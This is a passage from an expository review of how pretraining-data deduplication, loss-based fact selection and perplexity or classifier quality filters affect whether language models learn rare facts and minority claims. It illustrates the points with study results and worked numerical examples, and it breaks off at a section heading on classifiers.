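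The same manipulation erased the model's preference for newspaper style when the additional documents supported newspapers and novels equally often. When they supported novels nine times out of ten, the model favoured novels.

These results suggest that a minority claim's influence depends on who makes it as well as how often it appears. A claim could have more influence than its frequency implies if its sources usually agree with the majority, and less if they often dissent, even when the claim is correct. The experiments used invented facts and took place after pretraining, so they do not show how strong these effects are in a full training run.

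A claim that rarely appears in a model's answers may still be stored in the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as where they went to university. The researchers then estimated each model's prediction after each layer and compared these estimates with those for a copy of the model trained without the conflicting biographies.

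In both versions, predictions became more certain through most of the layers. In the last few layers, predictions from the models trained on conflicting data became less certain again as rival answers gained probability. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate parts of the network store the competing claims, but the evidence for this is indirect. The competing claims also appeared equally often, so the results do not show whether a heavily outnumbered claim would survive.

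### Conflicting documents in a prompt

Researchers have also tested larger models by putting conflicting documents in the prompt. The model can then compare the documents directly, whereas training usually presents them in different batches and updates the model's parameters after each one. These tests therefore show how models use evidence in a prompt, but not what they would have learned by training on it.

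*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. It measured how much the models' answers changed when each table had a named source. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users.

They then set one government table against two social media users who agreed with each other. When each user had a separate table, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. When one table named both users, the models kept to the government's answer, although the number of people supporting each side had not changed. Repeating one user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of independent sources.

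Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition on a 4-billion-parameter model by training it to give the same answers with and without repetition, and by telling it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and repeated text with no source, the effect fell by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The tests required immediate multiple-choice answers, so models that reason before answering might behave differently.

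Reasoning did help in *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which gave models documents labelled with web addresses. When a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed, GPT-4o failed to give the reliable document's answer in 10–34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources. The reasoning model o4-mini failed in 1–7%.

Both did much worse when the only relevant document was unreliable and they were instructed to ignore such sources, repeating the document's claim more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this task but still failed in 37–71% of cases. Newer models may do better. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models could often identify the more reliable source and still use the other one.

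Part of the problem may lie in pretraining, where documents usually have no source labels and a model rarely sees two accounts of the same subject together, so it has to infer reliability mostly from style.

### Losses beyond the baseline

Suppose a filter removes all 20 true documents in the earlier example. If the other 80 contain eight different errors, the filter changes the model's most likely answer from true to false. If they all contain the same error, the most likely answer was already false before filtering, so a test that counts only top answers would show no harm.

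The filter still does damage in the second case. Without it, about 20 of every 100 sampled answers would be true, and the model might also have learned that the true answer appears in certain kinds of source. After filtering, the true answer may no longer be recoverable from the model. To detect this loss, researchers need to measure the probability of the true answer or sample many answers from the models trained with and without the filter.

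Researchers also need to test models at more than one point in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo3 on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy did not improve steadily as training progressed.

On one arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 81%, then 0%, then 82% at points in training about 20 billion tokens apart, although its scores on common benchmarks were stable. A study that compared one saved version of a filtered model with one of an unfiltered model could mistake a swing like this for an effect of the filter.

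## Deduplication and rare facts in language models

Deduplication drops text that has too much in common with the rest of the data, whereas the filters described so far, such as loss filters, drop text that has too little. A page that resembles no other page survives deduplication, no matter how low a probability a model would assign it.

Deduplication increases the influence of pages that have no copies. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 cut their pool of web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion by removing repeated text (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Each page without copies then made up about four times as large a share of the pool as before. Deduplication threatens rare knowledge in two narrower cases, when pages share most of their wording but differ in one important fact, and when many sites have copied a fact from a single source.

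### Exact, near-duplicate and semantic matching

The simplest deduplication method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint, but it misses copies that differ by even one character. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) describe two methods that find more duplicates in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

Exact-substring matching finds repeated passages by joining all the documents into one long sequence and sorting every suffix, meaning the text from a given position to the end. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other in the sorted list. For the word "banana", the list begins "a", "ana", "anana", which puts the two occurrences of "ana" side by side. When two documents share a passage of at least 50 tokens, the method cuts the passage from one of them and keeps the rest of that document.

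Near-duplicate matching compares whole documents. It splits each one into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and measures how many runs two documents share:

J = number of runs in both documents / number of runs in either document

Comparing every pair in a web corpus would take too long, so developers use an algorithm called MinHash. It applies a hash function, which turns each run into a number, and records the lowest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals J. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions in r groups of b, and flags a pair if all the numbers in any one group match:

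P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − Jᵇ)ʳ

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 groups of eight MinHash hashes. These settings flag about 5% of document pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, about 77% of pairs at 0.75, and almost all pairs at 0.9. They then kept one random document from each cluster of matches.

Changing one word in a 500-word article alters at most five of its 496 five-word runs, which leaves the Jaccard similarity at 0.98. MinHash will therefore treat a copy with a corrected date as a duplicate of the original.

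Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning instead of wording. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and the method drops documents whose embeddings are very close. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods, including D4, which combines two earlier ways of using embeddings to remove redundant text.

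Developers have a growing reason to remove texts that repeat the same meaning in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but pointed in increasingly similar directions in more capable ones, so a translated page acts increasingly like an exact copy. But Kazdan and colleagues also counted randomly deleting 5% of a text's words as preserving its meaning. Such an edit can remove a "not" or a date, and the result would still look like a duplicate by most measures of overall similarity.

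### How much text current pipelines remove

In 2021, Lee and colleagues used MinHash to search data sets for near-duplicates. It flagged 3% of the documents in C4, a cleaned web corpus, and 14% of those in a news corpus. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared more than 61,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated text copied their training data about a tenth as often as models trained on the original text, and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer steps. Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages, but they measured perplexity and copying, not how many facts the models could recall.

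Recent pipelines remove far more, partly because they combine many snapshots of the web. For Olmo 3, exact matching removed 67% of the web pages, and MinHash removed 23% of the rest. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 184.9 billion documents, and exact matching left 41.4 billion. After quality filtering, MinHash and semantic matching removed 72% of what remained. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates.

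### How many appearances a fact needs

Deduplication's effect on factual knowledge depends on whether extra copies of a text help a model learn. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, so how often a fact appears probably matters. They ruled out the possibility that questions about rare facts are harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

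In their retraining experiment, deleting the relevant documents lowered accuracy mainly on well-documented facts, which supports a causal link. Deduplication is a milder change because it leaves at least one copy of each text. The document counts are also too high. In a manual check of 300 documents that the method counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. By that estimate, a fact with ten relevant documents had about three that stated it.

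Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They had GPT-4 write passages about 120 invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the continued pretraining of OLMo, an earlier version of the Olmo models. A third of the passages appeared once, a third appeared ten times in identical words, and a third appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated appearances were 100 training steps apart. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

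Each appearance raised this probability, and the gain then faded. If t is the amount of training since the last appearance, the fraction of the gain that remains follows

retained(t₂) ≈ retained(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. On sentences taken directly from the passages, a 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining had an a of 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases. With each tenfold increase in t, it therefore lost about a quarter of the original gain from identical copies and about a fifth of the gain from paraphrases.

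The model initially gained more from identical copies than from paraphrases but lost that gain faster, and after 2,000 steps the improvement was similar for both. This complicates the usual case for deduplication. If a fact appears only in ten copies of one press release, deduplication leaves just one, even though the ten copies can teach the fact to a model about as well as ten separate articles would.

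Extending the fitted line to zero gives the point at which the model would have lost the whole gain. For the same model and sentences, that point is about 105 billion tokens after the last identical copy and 234 billion after the last paraphrase. On paraphrased test sentences, the two figures are almost equal, at 95 and 87 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that a fact that recurs less often than some threshold can never accumulate enough probability to appear in the model's answers, however long training lasts. In a run of six trillion tokens, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced appearances to recur every 100 billion tokens.

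The threshold is more a hypothesis than a measurement. Chang and colleagues continued training for only about six billion tokens after the last insertion, so their estimates extrapolate more than tenfold beyond the data. They did not test whether the model could answer questions about the facts. The estimates also fell by a factor of dozens when they trained on smaller batches, and a larger model gained more from each appearance of a fact than a smaller one.

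If the idea is roughly right, a fact that appears on only one page is at risk with or without deduplication, and removing copies of other pages can only reduce that risk. If deduplication shrinks a corpus to a quarter of its size and the developer still trains on the same number of tokens, the model sees that page four times as often on average.

### Copied falsehoods and copied truths

For disputed claims, the effect of deduplication depends on which answer has more copies. Suppose 900 web pages give a false answer to a question, all copies of three texts, and another 20 pages give the true answer, each in its own words. Deduplication reduces the 900 pages to three and keeps all 20 of the others. The true answer's share of the pages rises from 2% to 87%, and a model that reproduces these frequencies would switch from mostly giving the false answer to mostly giving the true one.

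Now suppose that 300 pages state the false answer, each in different wording, while the 20 pages with the true answer all copy the text of one research paper. Deduplication keeps all 300 pages and reduces the 20 to one.

| Case | Pages with the true answer, before → after | Pages with the false answer, before → after | True answer's share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied falsehood | 20 → 20 | 900 → 3 | 2% → 87% |
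| Copied truth | 20 → 1 | 300 → 300 | 6% → 0.3% |

The second case arises only when pages are almost identical. If 20 articles each quote one paragraph of the paper and then discuss it at length, MinHash will probably keep them all. Exact-substring matching will also keep the articles, but it will cut the quoted paragraph from 19 of them. Those 19 will then contain the claim only if their writers also restated it.

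In both cases, deduplication counts different wordings, which are an imperfect sign of independent sources. If 300 bloggers paraphrased the same mistaken article, they would count as 300 separate sources. Language models make such rewriting easy. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close each document in a corpus was to its nearest neighbour. Unexpectedly similar documents began to accumulate in model-written text at about a tenth of the corpus size at which they did in ordinary web text.

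The order of deduplication and filtering also matters. In the copied-falsehood example, a model that matched frequencies would have a loss of 3.83 on the true answer before deduplication and 0.14 afterwards. A filter that drops everything with a loss above 3 would delete all 20 true pages if it ran before deduplication, but would keep them if it ran after. Pipelines differ in this order, though their main filters are based on quality instead of loss. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus of more than a thousand languages, removes near-duplicates before most of its filtering, while CuraWeb removes them after.

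### When removing more copies makes a model worse

Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating across all 96 of their web snapshots produced models barely better than those trained without deduplication, although they had expected it to give the best results. They began with the newest snapshot and compared each older one with everything already processed, which removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots.

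To find out why, they split a 2013 snapshot into the text that deduplication had kept and the text it had removed, then removed repeats within the second group and trained a model on each. The kept text was worse, with more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages from 2013 probably also appeared in later snapshots, so deduplication removed the old copies, while much of the text found only in 2013 was junk. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

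Few people copy either rare knowledge or junk, so, as with Feldman's singletons, counting copies can't separate the useful cases from the worthless ones.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found a similar effect in DCLM-Baseline. They sampled 138 billion of its 3.8 trillion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. The table gives each model's average score on 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU.

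| How the sample was drawn | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| At random after deduplicating the whole corpus | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Only documents with at least seven duplicates, one copy each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

A random sample this small contains few repeats, so the first two samples differed mainly in which documents they were likely to include. Without deduplication, texts with many copies were more likely to be sampled, and these texts tended to be better.

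The third method went further and discarded more than 96% of the documents, including every one without copies. Although it used duplicate counts, it worked more like outlier removal than deduplication, and it removed any fact that appeared on only one page. The average score still rose, so developers who rely on standard benchmarks are unlikely to notice when a pipeline removes such pages.

Repetition can do more harm in a small corpus. *Primus* (2025) reports that deduplication reduced one part of its collection of cybersecurity text from 1.21 billion to 0.23 billion tokens. A model trained on the deduplicated text did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on an equally large random sample that still contained duplicates. With so little text, the duplicates probably displaced material that the model would not see elsewhere.

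### Giving copies less weight instead of removing them

Several developers now use the number of copies of a document as information. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open 65-billion-parameter model, argues that only some duplication indicates good content. It recommends recording such signals so that developers can use them to weight documents.

*FineWeb2* describes an earlier scheme that keeps one copy of each text and repeats it according to how many copies it had. Texts with about 5 to 100 copies appear five times, and those with 101 to 1,000 appear eight times. In the copied falsehood example, each of the three false originals had about 300 copies, so they would appear 24 times in total, against 20 true pages. The true answer's share would be 45%, compared with 2% without deduplication and 87% with full deduplication. In the copied truth example, its share would be 1.6%, compared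 with 6% without deduplication and 0.3% with full deduplication. Partial weighting therefore reduces both the benefit and the damage of full deduplication.

The FineWeb2 developers chose how many times to repeat each text after deduplication by checking how often their quality filters rejected texts with different numbers of copies in the original data. In French, the filters rejected both unique texts and the most heavily copied ones more often than average, and most other languages they checked had a similar pattern. The developers therefore repeated the moderately copied texts with the lowest rejection rate ten times, and kept only one copy of each unique or most heavily copied text. This improved benchmark scores, but it gives a fact on a unique page a tenth of the weight of a fact on one of the repeated pages. The Olmo 3 developers also repeated texts after deduplicating, using up to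 seven copies, but they based the number on a quality score.

SoftDedup takes the opposite approach and gives unusual text more weight. He and colleagues train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it, and use it to calculate p, the typical probability per token in a document. They sort the documents into groups by p and sample each group with weight

W ∝ (1/p)ᵀ

The setting T controls how much the weights differ. Since 1/p is the document's perplexity, this method gives more weight to the kind of text that a perplexity filter removes. In the main experiments, the most unusual group had about ten times the weight of the most common one. The method can't distinguish rare knowledge from garbled text, so it depends on other filters to remove the garbled text.

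He and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% without SoftDedup, 37.4% with a corpus deduplicated by MinHash instead, and 38.6% with SoftDedup. SoftDedup scored higher than the MinHash corpus on one set of factual questions (5.4% vs. 4.6%) but lower on two others (16.4% vs. 17.7% and 3.4% vs. 5.7%). The MinHash corpus had also gone through additional cleaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. The results don't clearly show that giving unusual text extra weight improves recall of facts.

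### Near-identical texts with different facts

Deduplication can erase a rare fact most directly by merging two texts that differ only in that fact. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 and Wikipedia were identical except for names, places, dates and similar details. One pair of Wikipedia pages listed the winners in two categories of the same television award, with the same introduction on each page. Dropping either page would remove its winners from the corpus unless they also appeared on another page.

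Semantic deduplication extends this risk to pages that share less wording. Li and colleagues give pages of tax rates for different jurisdictions as an example of redundancy that MinHash misses. Some of their clusters of such pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents. The pages may teach a model nothing new about language, but each can contain a tax rate that appears nowhere else.

Deduplication can also remove corrections, because a corrected article usually repeats most of the original. Suppose ten near-identical copies of an article are online and one corrects a false date. If the pipeline keeps one copy at random, the correction has a one-in-ten chance of surviving. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the copy with the most recent crawl date, which helps when a site updates its own page but not when the crawler later visits another site that still has the old version.

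In the CuraWeb study, Li and colleagues measured how often semantic matching is wrong in general by having GPT-4o judge pairs of documents at different levels of embedding similarity, where 1 is the maximum. Of the pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not true duplicates. Of those between 0.95 and 0.96, just above a commonly used cut-off, 54.5% were not true duplicates.

To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues require more than one match before they drop a document. Each match adds two to eight points, depending on its similarity, and a document is dropped when its total reaches about ten. This lowered the error rate to 28% in the highest range and 30% in the range just above 0.95. A correction that closely resembles only one other text would survive this step, since one match adds at most eight points, but one that resembles two or more remaining versions of a popular article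 could still be dropped.

These error rates combine wrong matches of every kind, so they don't measure how often deduplication merges a correction with the text it corrects. A corrected copy might not count as a wrong match at all, because Li and colleagues regard pages that differ only in their numbers as redundant. A direct test would run pairs of original and corrected articles through a deduplication pipeline and record which version of each pair remained.

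## Dropping facts so that a language model remembers more

Removing facts from a training corpus can increase how many facts a language model learns. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) trained GPT-2 Small (110 million parameters) from scratch on an annotated Wikipedia corpus. When they used training loss to select the data, the model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities, such as people and places, as with ordinary training. This matched the number memorized by a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus.

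Small-loss selection also relies on training loss, and it can discard nearly every example of a rare class. The difference here is that a small language model can run out of capacity, whereas Feldman's earlier argument for memorizing every singleton assumed a learner with unlimited capacity.

### How many facts a model can hold

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, so a birthday takes log₂ 365, or 8.51 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled data sets of facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was compressed to 8 bits. At that rate, GPT-2 Small could hold 220 million bits, or about 26 million birthdays. It would actually hold far fewer, because it also has to store names and the patterns of ordinary language.

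A model reaches this limit only if its training repeats each fact often enough. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*.

Other measurements find a memorization limit that rises in proportion to model size. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-like models. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found the same proportional growth in one-layer and twelve-layer models.

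Basareh and colleagues argue that these studies underestimate capacity because the models had too little training and too little tuning of their settings. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed to memorize every fact (the number of values it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

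However, that result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate set of parameters for each entity and relation. If the number of entities grows in proportion to the number of facts, the total number of parameters grows at least as fast, so the result does not show that a model can store ever more facts per parameter.

Estimates also differ on how large a model must be to store everything in a reference work. Slides for *Physics of Language Models* predict that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. An earlier study by Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing Wikidata, a large database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues point out that this study made only 50 to 200 passes through the data, although recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. The largest current models may therefore have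 room for most of Wikipedia. Capacity is a tighter constraint for small models, and for facts scattered across the whole web.

### Too many birthdays for 20,000 bits

Ye and colleagues show that accuracy falls below the capacity limit whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold. Training minimizes average loss, and storing part of every fact can reduce that loss just as much as storing some facts completely. A full model therefore doesn't necessarily store as many complete facts as fit and ignore the rest.

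Suppose a model has room for 20,000 bits, and its training data contains 4,700 birthdays, all equally common. Storing them all would take about 40,000 bits. If the model spreads its capacity evenly, it stores 4.26 bits about each birthday. That narrows 365 possible dates to about 19, so the model picks the right date about 5% of the time and gets 246 birthdays right.

If the model instead stores half of the birthdays completely and nothing about the others, it gets about 2,356 right, including a few lucky guesses. The average loss is 2.95 in both cases. With even spreading, every birthday has that loss, while with complete storage of half, the loss is 0 for one half and 5.90 for the other. Training by loss alone therefore doesn't favor storing half completely, even though it gives almost ten times as many correct answers.

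Removing birthdays from the data makes the better solution more likely. The table is based on the assumption that the model spreads its capacity evenly over the remaining birthdays and guesses the removed ones at random.

| Birthdays in the training data | Possible dates left for each | Correct answers out of 4,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,700 | 19.1 | 246 |
| 3,525 | 7.1 | 496 |
| 2,350 | 1 | 2,356 |
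| 1,175 | 1 | 1,185 |

The best result comes from keeping exactly as many birthdays as the model can hold. Deleting more than that removes facts the model had room for.

The assumption of even spreading is extreme. The 1.3-fold gain on Wikipedia suggests that ordinary training already stores many facts completely. Ye and colleagues also tested their method on partly artificial data sets of high-entropy facts, which are hard to guess from anything else, and selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit.

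### Why uneven frequencies make it worse

According to Ye and colleagues, accuracy falls further when some facts are much more common than others. Part of the reason may be that most of the training time goes to facts the model already knows.

Suppose training includes a million exposures to 10,000 facts, and a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact. If all the facts are equally common, each gets 100 exposures and the model learns them all. If their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the most common fact gets about 102,000 exposures and the rarest gets about 10. The model then learns only 1,021 facts, and about two thirds of all exposures are to facts it has already learned.

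Very long training can remove this problem. Basareh and colleagues found that capacity grew in much the same way with Zipf-distributed facts as with equally common ones. But their experiments relied on two conditions that a web corpus doesn't offer. They included every fact in every training step, so even the rarest could get 40,000 exposures, and they looked for models large enough to memorize the whole data set.

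### Selecting facts by their loss

Ye and colleagues designed their selection schemes to do two things: limit the number of facts in the training data and make their frequencies more even. Loss can serve both purposes, because it shows which facts the model has learned and which it has not. A simple rule with both effects could work like this:

1. Train on all the facts until the model has learned some of them.
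2. Drop the facts whose loss is still close to that of a random guess.
3. Show the facts with a loss near zero less often.
4. Use the freed training steps for the facts in between.

For example, suppose the losses on three birthdays are 0.1, 3 and 5.9 after the first step. The model has learned the birthday with a loss of 0.1, so it needs fewer exposures. It has partly learned the one with a loss of 3, which now gets more exposures. Its prediction for the one with a loss of 5.9 is no better than a guess, and the rule drops that birthday. Small-loss selection would instead favour the birthday that the model already knows.

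At the start of training, all three birthdays have a loss of about 5.9, so applying the second step immediately could drop any of them. Applying it too late would waste much of the training on facts that the model cannot retain.

According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that are "just taking up space without being learnable" and puts more emphasis on "rarer but learnable facts", so some rare facts benefit. The most common facts appear less often in training, which probably does little harm if the model has already learned them well. The summary does not specify how common the skipped facts are, but the rarest are likely to be among them, because small models have trouble learning facts below a certain frequency.

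The comparison with the larger model also shows that capacity was not the only limit. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, a model with 1.3 billion parameters could hold almost 12 times as much as one with 110 million, but with ordinary training it learned only about 1.3 times as many entity facts from the same corpus. The larger model probably had unused room because it saw many facts too few times to learn them. Evening out how often facts appear would help with this problem, while limiting the number of facts would help a model that lacks room. The overall gain does not show how much each change contributed.

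### The threshold for learning a fact

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experimental set-up but made some of the people in the data much more common than others. The smallest models learned only the most common facts, and larger models learned rarer ones too. Each model size had a threshold frequency below which the model failed to learn a fact, even after seeing it many times.

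Pan and colleagues explain the threshold by treating training as compression. Storing a birthday takes 8.51 bits of the model's capacity, but it saves up to 8.51 bits each time the model predicts that birthday. Storing a birthday that appears 1,000 times in the corpus therefore saves up to 8,510 bits, while storing one that appears ten times saves up to 85. A full model can reduce its loss by storing the rarer birthday only if it drops something that saves fewer bits. A larger model also has room for information that saves fewer bits, so its threshold is lower.

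Facts also compete with everything else in the corpus, such as grammar and common phrases. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes earlier work that mixed random facts with a more complex source of text. The mixture changed how models divided their capacity and produced phase transitions, or abrupt changes in how much they learned. The paper is mainly about separating general rules from isolated facts, which compete for the same limited space. A developer could therefore push facts below the threshold without deleting any of them, by adding a lot of other text.

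Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived an exact version of this competition for a simple model that learns several tasks at once. Each task depends on a set of features, and the value of learning a feature is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A model with room for N features does best by learning the N with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08. A model with room for three features learns three from the common task and nothing about the rare one. With room for four, it also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

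Changing the data mixture can have the same effect as enlarging the model. If the rare task makes up 20% of the data instead of 8%, the utility of its strongest feature rises to 0.20. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.09, so a model with room for three features learns two from the common task and one from the rare task. It no longer learns the common task's third feature, but the other two cover most of that task. Making the frequencies of facts more even can help a model learn rare facts in a similar way.

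Huang and colleagues also tested how models retain what they learn about a rare task. They withheld the task for up to about 1,280 training steps at a time, then included enough examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Small models learned something from each of these batches but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger models kept more of it and built on it when the task returned. They had already learned the common tasks well, so their updates for those tasks had become weak and overwrote less of what they had learned about the rare one.

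The researchers then added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Learning a task differs from memorizing a birthday, but the result supports the idea that small models lose rare material because other data competes with it.

### Recall across 38 models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for the same pattern in existing models. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to topics with fewer than 50 publications. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references roughly followed

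quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the other three Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74–94% within single families of models.

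Model size affected the score more than the number of works on a topic did. In three of the four families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. This effect may be smaller because additional works introduce new facts to learn as well as repeating existing ones.

These scores rise gradually, whereas Pan and colleagues found a threshold. The two results are compatible because each topic contains facts of many frequencies. As a model grows, more of these facts pass the threshold, so the average score rises gradually. The scores probably overstate models' knowledge of a topic, because each model chose its own references and may have listed the best-known ones.

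Smith and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other stored facts. They propose that this interference is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts, so quadrupling N would halve the signal a fact needs. They present this explanation as consistent with their data but not proven by it.

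### What the model loses

A model can learn more facts in total and still miss some that it would otherwise have learned. Suppose ordinary training teaches a model 1,000 facts and selection teaches it 1,300, a ratio of 1.3. Selection may have added 300 facts and removed none, or added 500 and removed 200.

A rule that drops only what a model has failed to learn should mostly remove facts the model could not have recalled anyway, but it can also remove partial knowledge. In the birthday example, a model trained on everything narrows each birthday to about 19 dates. A model trained after selection can recall half of the birthdays exactly but has no information about the rest. If a prompt later included a clue, such as the month of birth, the model trained on everything could often combine the clue with what it had stored, while the other model would have only the clue for the birthdays that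 were dropped.

The losses could be greater if developers reuse the selected data. A fact that a model with 110 million parameters cannot learn may be easy for one with 10 billion. But if a developer publishes only the data selected for the small model, a larger model trained on it cannot learn the dropped facts. Developers can avoid this by keeping the full corpus and repeating the selection for each model size. They can also store the dropped documents in a searchable database and supply them to the model when a user asks about those facts.

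Selecting facts by loss also ignores whether they are true. The rule would drop a correct birthday that appears too rarely and give extra exposures to a misprinted one that appears often enough to be learnable. A model could therefore match more of its training data without knowing more true facts.

For disputed claims, the outcome may depend on whether the pipeline drops facts before or after it evens out their frequencies. In the earlier case of ninety documents with answer A and ten with answer B, a rule that dropped facts with a persistent loss above 2 would remove B, whose loss settles at 2.303. If the pipeline first cut A's documents to ten, the loss on both answers would settle at 0.693, and the same rule would keep both. This would help a correct minority claim, but it would equally help a hoax that ten websites repeat and ninety contradict.

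## Quality filters for web text

Language model developers usually filter web pages for quality before training. The two most common tools are perplexity filters, which keep pages whose perplexity under a reference model falls within a chosen range, and classifiers, which keep pages that resemble a chosen set of good text. Both score whole pages or long blocks of text, so the main risk to a rare fact or minority claim is that they will discard the pages that state it because of their language, topic or format.

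### Perplexity filters

*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version of perplexity filtering. Developers train a small, 137-million-parameter reference model on a random part of the corpus and use it to compute the perplexity of every block of text. They keep the half of the blocks whose perplexity is closest to the median. The filter therefore removes text whose word sequences are unusual in that corpus, including minority languages, specialist notation and computer code.

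Seo and colleagues measured the effect on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on Dolma, an open corpus that is mostly English web pages and about 13% code. In the table, 0 is the score expected from guessing, and 100 means every answer is right.

| Additional filter | Average of five skills | World knowledge | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Classifier | 7.1 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
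| Perplexity | 8.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Prior-based | 9.2 | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The perplexity filter nearly doubled the score for world knowledge but cut the score for symbolic problems, such as mathematics and algorithms, by 40%. Seo and colleagues think the filter removed small but useful portions of code and mathematics.

The prior-based filter approximates a perplexity filter without a reference model. It looks up how common each token is in the corpus, calculates the mean and standard deviation of these frequencies for each block of text, and drops the blocks furthest from the median on either measure. Selecting half of a sample of about 6 billion tokens from Dolma took 15 minutes, compared with 216 hours of processor time for the perplexity filter.

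Such a filter can flag good text because it is rare. Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia pages to an English corpus and used the mean to flag the most unusual 10% of all blocks. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, the filter flagged nearly all of it. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese blocks about as often as a random filter would, although the pages were equally good in both cases. Seo and colleagues consider it an advantage that the filter removes a language when there is little of it, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But the filter would also discard a small body of correct text in a language the model had already learned from other data.

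Unusual words in otherwise ordinary English are much less likely to make a page fail the filter. The researchers inserted invented technical terms into 512-token blocks that started near the median. After six insertions, all the blocks stayed within the middle half of the distribution, and after nine, 67% did. Wikipedia articles mention their own title only about once per block, so a single obscure name would rarely cause a page to fail. Blocks that are already unusual in other ways would fail after fewer insertions.

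### Classifiers trained on a chosen set

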